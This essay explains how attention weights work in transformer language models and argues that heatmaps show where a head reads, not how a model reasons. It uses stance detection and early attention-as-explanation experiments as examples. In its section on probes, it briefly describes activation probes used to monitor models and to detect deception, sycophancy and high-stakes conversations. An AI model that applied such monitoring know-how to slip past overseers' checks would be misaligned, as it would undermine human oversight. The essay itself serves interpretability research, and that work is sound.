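# Whether attention weights are valid evidence of how language models reason

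## What is an attention weight, and what would make it evidence of reasoning?

A language model is a program that computes which token, a word or fragment of a word, is likely to come next in a text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the design from which nearly every large language model descends. A transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position and updates those vectors through a stack of layers. Much of the updating happens at each position separately. Attention is the part that carries information between positions, and an attention weight is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much one position takes from another.

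Every token gets a weight, so the weights are easy to display as a heatmap, which seems to show which words the model was using. Vaswani and colleagues thought that attention "could yield more interpretable models". *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) went further and called each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". Researchers have disputed that reading since 2019, and *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the debate. Part of the problem, according to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020), is that people who offer attention as an explanation often don't make clear what they want it to explain.

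### How a head computes its weights

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. A head has its own learned matrices, and with them it turns the vector at every position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what a position is looking for, the key for what a position offers to be matched against, and the value for what the head can copy from it. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is:

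Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ takes the dot product of every query with every key (multiply the entries pairwise, then add the results), which gives one score per pair of positions. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make training difficult, so Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Their vectors had 64 entries, so they divided by 8. In a model that generates text, a mask also sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

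The softmax then turns scores into weights. For example, if one query's scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax raises e (about 2.718) to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. It then divides each result by their sum, 11.11, to get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The weights sum to 1, so each one is a share of the total rather than an absolute amount. Adding ten to all three scores doesn't change the weights. Removing the first token raises the second token's weight from 0.24 to 0.73, even though the second token's score stays the same. A dark patch on a heatmap can therefore mean that a token matched the query well, or only that the other tokens matched the query worse.

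Finally, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. It multiplies that sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the running vector at the query's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this as moving information from one token to another, and they point out that where the head reads is completely separable from what it copies. A heatmap of attention weights shows only where the head reads, which the queries and keys determine. It doesn't show what the head copies, which depends on the values and the output matrix.

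### A sentence with two targets

One sentence will serve as the example throughout:

> The new tram line is late again, but the bus drivers have been wonderful.

Stance detection is the task of classifying a text as for, against or neutral towards a given target, which can be a person, group, thing or claim. The right label depends on the target. It is "against" when the target is the tram line, "for" when the target is the bus drivers, and "neutral" when the target is cyclists.

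Stance differs from sentiment, the general emotional tone of a text, because stance depends on a target. Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, cite the tweet "The biggest terror threat in the World is climate change". Its tone is grim, but its label is "favor" because the target is the claim that climate change is the real concern. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) also notes that one text can take different stances depending on the target. A good classifier must account for this. Target sensitivity is the degree to which a classifier's output changes when only the target changes.

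Now suppose that a classifier, asked about the tram line, answers "against", and that someone produces a heatmap with "tram", "line" and "late" in dark red. It looks like an explanation. There are at least three things it could be claiming:

- **Reading:** the head read from this token.
- **Influence:** this token changed the output.
- **Reasoning:** the model reached its answer by considering this token in this way.

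### Reading

An attention weight is good evidence that a head read from a position, since the head used that number in its computation. But the weight alone doesn't show how the model used what the head read.

Each attention weight belongs to one head, in one layer, at one reading position. The smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) lists LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open model, as having 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 in total. If every word and punctuation mark in the tram sentence is one token, the sentence has 16 tokens, so each head computes 136 weights and the smallest GPT-2 computes 19,584. A single heatmap shows either one head or an average over many, and the picture may depend a good deal on that choice.

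In many recent models, attention weights cover only some of the layers that move information between tokens. These hybrid models replace most full attention layers with linear ones, which compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size and have no softmax weights to plot. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for every full attention layer, so its largest version has full attention in 15 of 60 layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports 69 linear layers and 24 global attention layers in Kimi K3, so a heatmap of that model's attention weights leaves out about three quarters of the layers that move information between tokens.

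Above the first layer, the vector at "wonderful" no longer represents only that word. Earlier heads may have copied information from "bus drivers" into it. One of Bastings and Filippova's main objections is that a weight reflects one point in the computation, where the representations may already have mixed in information from other inputs. So "the head read from this token" strictly means that the head read from this position, whatever information it held by then.

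### Influence

To show that "late" changed the output, someone has to change "late". They can blank the word out, rerun the classifier, and compare the probability of "against" with its probability for the full sentence. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.4 (invented figures), the word mattered. If it stays at 0.9, the word on its own did not decide the output, even if it is dark on the heatmap. Bastings and Filippova describe this method, occlusion, as one of several input attribution methods, which score how much each input token influenced an output. They argue that people should use these methods instead of attention to find out which words mattered.

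Influence is a stronger claim than reading because reading is necessary for it but not sufficient. In an ordinary transformer, "late" can affect the processing at another position only if some head reads from the position of "late" or from one its information has already reached. But a head can put most of its weight on "late" and copy very little, or copy something that later layers don't use.

Deleting words also has problems. "The new tram line is again" is an unnatural sentence, and the probability may fall just because the input is strange. Replacing the deleted word with "punctual" is a fairer test. Deleting one word at a time also more or less assumes that words contribute independently. If either of two words is enough for a classifier to choose "against", deleting only one of them won't change the result.

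Recent work on large models still relies on tests of this kind. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores its method by deleting whole sentences from prompts and measuring how far the probability of the original output falls. In its tests on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, with 500 examples from two question sets, the method beat the baselines in all 40 comparisons. The paper concludes that the method better captures the models' "causal reasoning", but the test measures only whether the highlighted sentences mattered, not what the model did with them.

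Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) put this distinction in general terms in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals about a particular case, and argue that evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. A method that only computes statistics from ordinary runs of a model stays on the bottom rung, so by that test a heatmap belongs there and a deletion experiment belongs one rung up. Overclaiming seems to be common. Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half of 186 claims from 50 papers could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed, though they had to infer the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which researchers use loosely.

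### Reasoning

One stance classifier might connect "late" to the tram line and base its output on that connection. Another might follow a cruder rule learned from its training data and output "against" whenever the text contains a complaint. When the target is the tram line, both could produce the same heatmap, and both could stop outputting "against" when "late" is removed. Only the first reaches its output in the way the heatmap suggests. Changing the target to the bus drivers reveals the difference, because the second classifier still outputs "against".

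So a claim about reasoning needs evidence of why the head attended to that token, what it copied, and how later layers used the copy. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, show how much work this takes even in a simple case. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt", and the model added "Sally". An earlier analysis had traced this answer to the first "Sally" token, which amounts to saying that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". "This is not a useful explanation", they write, because it leaves open why the model attended to that token rather than another.

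Kamath and colleagues split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can label. The important heads combined two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on the "Sally" token in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, and only where it fed into the attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names. The researchers suspect that they had to alter so many heads because others compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

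Even a successful intervention may not single out one mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026) make this point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*: "Validation is not identification". Their best example is a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues, who altered what looked like the right direction in a model's internal space and got the behaviour they expected, then got the same behaviour from a direction at right angles to it. An experiment can show what changed, but attributing the change to one particular mechanism requires assumptions, for instance that the intervention did not activate a parallel route. None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu audited had a section stating such assumptions, but they chose the papers by hand, so this is not an estimate for the whole field.

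### Faithful and plausible explanations

People can't tell whether a heatmap is good by looking at it, because an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing these two properties. A faithful explanation matches what actually produced the output, while a plausible one convinces people. Their worst case is a judge who sees a plausible but false explanation for a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

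The red patches on "tram", "line" and "late" look right because a person would have used those words. This compares the heatmap with the reader's own reasoning and doesn't test whether it matches the model's. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation can measure only plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

A heatmap that helps people make better decisions doesn't necessarily show how the model reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the heatmaps showed how the system reached its answers.

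Readers also misjudge the importance scores they are shown. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences each, with words coloured by random scores, and asked how important a given word had been "to the model". The ratings should have depended only on colour, but they also varied with word length, sentence length and the word's emotional charge. Participants rated short words as less important than their colour indicated. Showing the scores as bar charts instead removed the effect of word length. In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that the marking of adjacent words also changes the rating, so a reader may rate "late" differently at the same weight depending on whether the words beside it are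 dark.

Readers can misinterpret highlighted words even when the highlighting is accurate. Some classifiers first select part of a text and then base their decision on that part alone, so the highlighted words are provably all that the deciding component received. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tried to predict such models' decisions from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. For one model on film reviews, their predictions were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The positions can therefore reveal information about the decision that readers would naturally assume comes from the words' meaning, though this doesn't prove that the model used the positions.

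Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so it will always fail on some inputs, and one counterexample proves little. In their paper on defining faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. For example, a heatmap might track the deciding words well enough in texts that mention only the tram, but fail when the text also mentions the bus drivers.

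## How is attention used to show which topic or target a model weights in a prompt?

Researchers use two tools to see which topic or target a model weights in a prompt, such as a tram line or bus drivers, and both produce a heatmap. An attention reading summarises the weights that the model's own attention heads compute, such as the share that falls on a target's words. An attention probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal states, and it has its own attention weights. The model never uses the probe's weights, so anyone who confuses the two tools may attribute the probe's behaviour to the model.

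### Taking an attention reading

Suppose a chat model receives the tram sentence, followed by the question "What is the writer's stance towards the new tram line?", and answers with one word. The model computes the first token of its answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt, which can draw on everything before it. Sun and Kok (2024, *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*) therefore read the attention weights of the last prompt token. However, these weights can miss information that arrives indirectly. A head in an early layer may copy information from "late" to "tram line" in the question, and a later head may copy it from there to the last position. The last position would then put little weight on "late" even though the information had reached it.

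The target's tokens can be hard to find because models split words differently. In Jeon and Strube (2025), *Entity Tracking in Small Language Models*, a language learner's misspelling, "developpement", becomes two tokens in Google's Gemma 2 and three in Meta's Llama 3.2. Jeon and Strube matched phrases to tokens by their character positions, but discarded 1,970 of 128,549 sentences because the matching failed. In the tram prompt, the target's words also appear twice, once in the text and once in the question. Weight on the second mention shows only that a head attended to the question, so the attention totals for the two mentions should stay separate.

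That leaves hundreds of heads to choose from. Sun and Kok averaged all the heads in the last layer, and so did Jeon and Strube. An average is simple and hard to manipulate, but it can hide a specialised head. If one of 24 heads puts 0.60 of its weight on "tram line" and the other 23 put 0.02 there, the average is only 0.044. Selecting individual heads avoids this, but among 672 heads, some will probably favour the tram and others the bus drivers, so a researcher who looks at the results first can find a head that supports either conclusion. It is safer to choose the heads on one set of examples and report results on another.

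### When the method decides the answer

Which of two phrases ranks higher can depend on whether attention is totaled or averaged over each phrase's tokens. Suppose that "The new tram line" gets 0.08 of the last position's attention and "bus drivers" gets 0.06 (these figures are invented). The tram line ranks higher by total attention, but its phrase has four tokens and the other has two, so the bus drivers rank higher per token, with 0.03 compared to 0.02.

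Much of the weight may also fall on an attention sink, which is a token, usually the first, that draws much attention regardless of its meaning. Many models place a special marker before the text, and this marker often becomes the sink. If it takes 0.70, everything else in the prompt shares the remaining 0.30:

| Measure | "The new tram line" | "bus drivers" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 4 | 2 |
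| Total weight | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Weight per token | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Share of the remaining 0.30 | 27% | 20% |
| Share of the remaining 0.30, per token | 6.7% | 10% |

Leaving out the sink doesn't change the ranking within a prompt, because it divides both totals by the same 0.30, but it does affect comparisons between prompts. If the sink takes 0.85 in a second prompt and the tram phrase takes 0.04, the raw weight on the tram phrase has halved, but its share of what remains is still 27 per cent. If a model adds no start marker and the prompt opens with the tram sentence, "The" is the first token. The tram phrase would then include the sink, which could make its total very large for reasons unrelated to its topic.

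I don't think there is a single correct choice between totals and per-token figures. 

A phrase's total attention weight measures how much of what the head collected came from that phrase. The average weight per token measures how strongly the head attended to a typical token in the phrase, so a phrase scores lower if it contains "the". Comparing "tram line" with "bus drivers" avoids having to choose between the measures, because each phrase has two tokens and both measures rank the phrases the same way.

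An attention head may also give more weight to recent words regardless of their meaning, and "the bus drivers" comes later in the sentence. To remove most of this advantage, a researcher can swap the clauses ("The bus drivers have been wonderful, but the new tram line is late again") and average the attention weights across the two versions.

### Comparing with a baseline

Some words receive attention from almost everywhere in a prompt, so even a corrected share needs something to compare it with. Zhang (2026) gives a good example of such a comparison, using images, in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*. Zhang gave 4,887 photographs to two models that accept both images and text, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 26B, and prompted them either to search for a named object, such as a bottle, or to view the scene for a later memory test.

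For the search task, Zhang measured the attention weights from the object's name in the prompt, such as "bottle", to each part of the image. For each head, Zhang subtracted the weights from the rest of the prompt to the same parts and set negative results to zero. This left only the parts where the object's name put more weight than the other words did. Zhang then averaged the results across heads, counting heads more if they concentrated on a few parts, and blanked out two corners of the image that acted as attention sinks.

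The same subtraction would work for the tram prompt. Suppose the other words in the question have an average attention weight of 0.07 on "The new tram line" and 0.01 on "bus drivers". Subtracting these from 0.08 and 0.06 leaves 0.01 for the tram line and 0.05 for the bus drivers. The baseline words must come after the text, because earlier positions can't attend to later ones.

Zhang's maps did change with the instruction. The table shows how well the search maps correlated with where people looked when they were searching for the same object, and with where other people looked when they were memorising the scene:

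| Model and photographs | People searching | People memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, object present | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Gemma, object present | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, object absent | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Gemma, object absent | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The figures were much lower when the object was absent, which suggests that the attention maps mostly reflect a match between a word and a visible object it names. When asked where to look, the models gave answers that matched the searchers better than the attention maps did, with correlations of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.70 for Gemma when the object was present.

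Zhang chose the layers for the search maps by checking which ones best matched human gaze on 54 separate images, then kept that choice fixed. This guards against picking layers after seeing the main results, but it also means Zhang selected the layers for their similarity to human gaze. A match with human gaze makes a map plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, without showing that it is faithful. The maps are also read from the position of the object's name, so they show what that position attended to rather than what the model used to produce its answer.

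### What readings of text have found

Sun and Kok measured attention to study why a user's hint can lead a model to the wrong answer. They gave models two-option questions and added sentences such as "I think the answer is (B)" to some prompts. On questions about sports, this hint cut the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 75 to 61 per cent.

For one question, Sun and Kok added up the last prompt token's attention to every "A" and every "B". In Vicuna 7B, another small model, the hint raised the weight on "B" from 0.011 to 0.020 and lowered the weight on "A" from 0.0066 to 0.0044. In Mistral, the weight on "B" rose from 0.0007 to 0.023, which took it from less than half the weight on "A" to about 20 times that weight. They suggest that this shift "likely contributes to" the wrong answer.

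However, the hint contains a "B", so the total for the biased prompt includes at least one extra token. If the neutral prompt had one "B" and the biased prompt had two, Vicuna's weight per "B" would have fallen slightly, from 0.0112 to 0.0101, while Mistral's would still have risen sixteenfold. A fairer baseline would mention option B without recommending it. Even then, the comparison would show only that the attention and the answer changed together.

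Jeon and Strube measured attention to entities, which they defined as noun phrases of up to four words. For five small models, they calculated the share of attention between different tokens that involved at least one entity token. On film reviews, this share was over 70 per cent for every model, and they concluded that entities are the main anchors for attention in short, opinionated texts.

But we would expect a high figure even if the models had no preference for entities. Jeon and Strube illustrate their method with a phrase of 11 tokens, six of which belong to entities. Of the 55 pairs these tokens form, 45 include an entity token, so attention spread evenly over the pairs would score 82 per cent. The film reviews have a different mix of words, but without such a baseline, "over 70 per cent" doesn't show that the models favoured entities.

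Jeon and Strube also fine-tuned the models on labelled film reviews by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Accuracy at choosing among five sentiment labels rose by 7 to 26 percentage points. They attribute the gains to increased attention on entities, but their own table doesn't support this explanation. Attention between entity tokens, which they say rose in all five models, fell in four of them by 0.5 to 0.9 points and rose by only 0.04 points in the fifth. Attention between non-entity tokens, which they say decreased, rose in four.

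Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, compared attention maps with a behaviour that they could count. They gave three Llama 3 models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. A model could repeat the false capital from the prompt or give the answer it had learned in training. For each type of statement, they collected 870 answers per model. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, gave these results:

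| Form of the false statement | Did the maps show attention to the false capital? | Answers that repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Yes | 47.7% |
| Recent change ("has just become") | Yes | 4.3% |
| President's announcement | No, mostly to "The" | 16.8% |
| President's announcement of a recent change | No, mostly to "The" | 13.6% |

The maps showed attention to the false capital in the "recent change" case, but the model repeated it less often there than in the two cases where they showed none. Results were similarly mismatched for questions about Olympic winners, where the smallest model always repeated the false winner although the maps tended to highlight the wrong words. Bae and colleagues concluded that self-attention maps reveal little about which information a model prioritizes.

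This result is stronger evidence against raw attention maps than against other ways of reading attention. "The" opens the president's announcements, so it may have been an attention sink, and removing it might have made the maps fit the answers better. Bae and colleagues also made a second set of maps from the largest weight across the heads in each layer. These maps agreed better with the answers, but the paper includes only one example for each type of statement.

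The models' internal states did contain information about the conflict. Bae and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the vector at the first generated token to detect which source of knowledge the answer relied on. For the largest model, the probe's accuracy on the question-answering data rose from 66 per cent in the first layer to 99 per cent in the last. Probes trained on these questions and tested on programming tasks were mostly close to 50 per cent accurate, although accuracy reached 81 per cent in one layer of the largest model. The probes had therefore learned signals largely specific to the type of task.

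### How attention probes work

A linear probe of this kind takes one vector as its input, but a text has a vector for every token. A researcher can use only the last one, average them all, or train the probe to weight some tokens more than others. An attention probe does the last of these. The researcher runs the language model, saves the vectors x₁ to xₙ from one layer, and trains two new vectors, a query q and a value vector v, to predict a label:

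aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ)

The first line scores every token against the query and applies a softmax, as the model's own heads do. The second line adds up the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. The higher the total, the more it favours one label over the other. Training changes q and v but leaves the language model unchanged.

In the model's own heads, every position has its own query, so there is a weight for each pair of positions. A probe head uses the same learned query for every text, so it has one weight per token. A probe can also have several heads, each with its own query and value vector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) adds up the heads' results to get the final score.

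Researchers often start the probe's query at or near zero, so every token gets about the same weight and the probe begins by averaging the text. *ReLope* (2026) describes training as teaching the probe "where to read". An evenly coloured heatmap may therefore mean only that moving away from the average did little to improve the probe during training.

This design is usually traced to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), though *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) traces an attention probe to a 2024 paper by CH-Wang and colleagues. Kantamneni and colleagues were testing sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states into features that people can label. When probes built on these features could draw on the whole text, they seemed to beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6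 per cent of datasets. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through attention. The researchers added attention to strengthen the baseline, not to explain which words the language model used.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used the same design to monitor Llama 3.3 70B for conversations that could lead to serious harm. They trained several kinds of probe on synthetic examples and tested them on other data. Attention probes did best on the development data, but only slightly better than simple averaging, and last-token probes did consistently poorly. If equal weighting works almost as well, the label must be readable from much of the text, so the exact pattern of weights may not matter much.

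EleutherAI, an open-source research group, compared attention probes with mean and last-token probes on two small Gemma models, using two collections of datasets. One collection includes tweets labelled for their stance on abortion. On that collection, mean probes generally beat last-token probes. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes, while those with one head had mixed results against mean probes. On the other collection, last-token probes beat mean probes, and attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes. Adding heads generally improved accuracy but spread the attention more evenly over the text, which makes a heatmap less informative.

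In principle, EleutherAI's attention probe can copy either a mean probe or a last-token probe. A query of zero gives the average, and a strong enough preference for late positions puts all the weight on the last token. When the attention probe does worse than either one, the cause must therefore be its training or overfitting, not a limit on what the design can express. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found attention probes consistently worse than mean probes at first, and balancing the labels in the training data helped substantially. A probe's weights can thus depend on details of its training that are unrelated to the language model.

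### What a probe's weights show

EleutherAI also looked at which tokens its one-head probes weighted most. On a dataset of short biographies, the probe attended to gender-related words. It weighted those words because they helped it predict a label, so its attention doesn't show whether Gemma itself used them to judge the people described. The words would be directly useful if the label was gender, and they could also help if it was occupation, because some occupations in the data have more women than others.

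A researcher could run the model once, save its internal states, and train one probe to detect mentions of public transport and another to detect praise. In the tram sentence, the first might put most of its weight on "tram" and the second on "wonderful". The model's computation would be identical in both cases, so the difference between the heatmaps could come only from the labels the researcher chose.

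*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that each token's internal state already contains context from earlier tokens. This limits what a probe can show as much as it limits what the model's own attention weights can show. The probe's heatmap shows where the probe could read the label, which may not be where the information entered the prompt.

The weights also don't fully explain the probe's own output, which depends on the value vector too. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and values of 0.1, 3 and 0. The first token adds about 0.07 to the score and the second adds 0.72, although the first would look much darker on a heatmap. In a real example from McKenzie and colleagues, the probe gave the word "jammer" a high value, indicating high stakes, but put most of its attention on "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes.

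The probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its classification when the researchers deleted "emergency". This is good evidence that the word influenced the probe, but not that it changed Llama's answer, because the probe's output never goes back into Llama.

Some probes predict the model's own behaviour instead of a label that people assigned. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained attention probes to predict the final answers of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, from partway through their written reasoning. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict the answer much earlier than a monitor that read only the text. The models' internal states evidently contained information about the coming answer. But the tokens that a probe weights most help it predict the answer and did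 not necessarily cause it.

The information a probe reads most easily may not be what most affects the model's output. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes to detect deception, high stakes and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B. They then added the directions the probes found to the model's internal states to see whether its behaviour changed. For deception and high stakes, the type of probe that detected the behaviour best was not the type that changed it best, while for sycophancy the pattern reversed. The best layer for changing behaviour could also come well before the best layer for detecting it.

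## What did the first experiments on attention as explanation show?

The dispute over attention as explanation began in 2019 with classifiers far smaller than today's language models. Most of them had a recurrent encoder and a single attention layer. The encoder, usually a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), goes through a text one word at a time, once in each direction, and produces a vector for each word, its hidden state. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into a probability:

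p = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

Here hₜ is the hidden state at word t, αₜ is its attention weight, θ is a learned vector, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

Like an attention probe, such a classifier has one weight per word, but its weights help produce the model's own output. Attention has a good chance of working as an explanation here, because a researcher doesn't have to choose among heads or layers, and everything that reaches the final layer is first weighted by attention.

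### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explained an output faithfully, words with high weights should also count as important on other measures, and very different weights should lead to a different output. They tested both predictions on film reviews, news, tweets and hospital records, and on tasks where a model answers questions about a passage or compares two sentences.

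"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the output would change if the word's input vector changed slightly while the attention weights stayed fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and measures the change in the output. The paper compared each measure's ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

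Suppose attention ranks four words of the tram sentence as "late", "tram", "again", "the", and the gradient ranks them as "late", "again", "tram", "the". The rankings agree on the order of five of the six word pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The table gives the mean tau between attention and each measure for five of the datasets. Where there are two figures, each is for texts with one of the two labels.

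| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hospital summaries (no diabetes or diabetes) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles that require two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

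Across all the datasets, the BiLSTM's mean tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Ignoring ties, even a tau of 0.47 means that attention and gradients rank more than a quarter of word pairs in opposite orders. At 0.08, the orders differ for 46 per cent of pairs, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The last column comes from a simpler model, whose encoder processes each word separately before the attention layer averages the results. Its mean tau ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM did worse because each of its hidden states can carry information from every word in the text, so a weight on the state at "late" isn't necessarily a weight on the word "late". Their title is therefore broader than their results, which are evidence mainly against attention over recurrent encoders.

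They also acknowledged that noise could lower tau, because a long text contains many irrelevant words and the order in which two methods rank them is mostly arbitrary. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two still agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

### Changing the weights by hand

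In their second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. For a film review containing the words "what a waste of time", the classifier gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive, with a high weight on "waste". The median change in that probability after shuffling was only 0.006. Every dataset included texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling the weights barely changed the output.

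In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) later found a likely reason. They measured how closely the hidden states in a text point in the same direction, with 1 meaning that they all do. LSTM encoders scored between 0.43 and 0.77, while random vectors scored between 0.02 and 0.30. If the hidden states are nearly alike, changing the attention weights barely changes their weighted average.

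Mohankumar and colleagues then trained LSTMs with a penalty for similar hidden states. On IMDb reviews, the similarity score fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent. Shuffling the attention weights changed these models' outputs considerably. So the small effect of shuffling in models trained without the penalty came largely from the encoder and isn't a general property of attention.

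Jain and Wallace went beyond random shuffling and searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. For each text, they looked for k alternative sets of weights, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that solve this problem:

maximise Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + [1 / k(k − 1)] Σᵢ﹤ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ(x, α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(x, α̂)) ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the text, α̂ is the classifier's original weights and ŷ is the output. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of weights are. It is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when no word has weight in both. The first sum pushes the alternatives away from the original weights, and the second away from one another. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the change in the output. With two labels, it is the change in the probability of either one. Jain and Wallace limit this change to ε, which they set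 at 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering.

For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace concluded that nobody can say the classifier classified the review as negative because it attended to "waste", since attending to "was" would have produced the same output.

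The clearest exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the classifier had detected diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search could find only weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so the output changes when those words lose their weight. For summaries without diabetes, the search again found very different weights. This makes sense if the classifier outputs "no diabetes" whenever it finds none of those words, because no particular word then needs a high weight.

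### Erasing the most attended item

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They ignored the encoder and tested only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by their effect on the decision. Their main models had two attention layers, the first combining words into sentence vectors and the second combining those into a document vector. They tested only the final layer, so in these models each item they erased represented a whole sentence. The models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp.

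To erase an item, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the other weights to sum to 1 again. Without this scaling, the weighted sum would shrink to a size the final layer had never received in training, which alone might change the output.

"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) compared the effect of erasing the most attended item with the effect of erasing a random one. Erasing the most attended item usually changed the output probabilities more, and in most of the exceptions the two items had nearly equal attention weights. On Yahoo Answers, erasing the most attended sentence changed the decision when erasing a random sentence did not in 8.7 per cent of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.3 per cent. Attention weights therefore carried some information about which items were important to the output.

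In most cases, however, neither erasure changed the decision. The share of such cases ranged from 84.2 per cent on IMDb to 89.6 per cent on Yahoo Answers. This isn't strong evidence against attention as explanation, because several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to reveal the topic.

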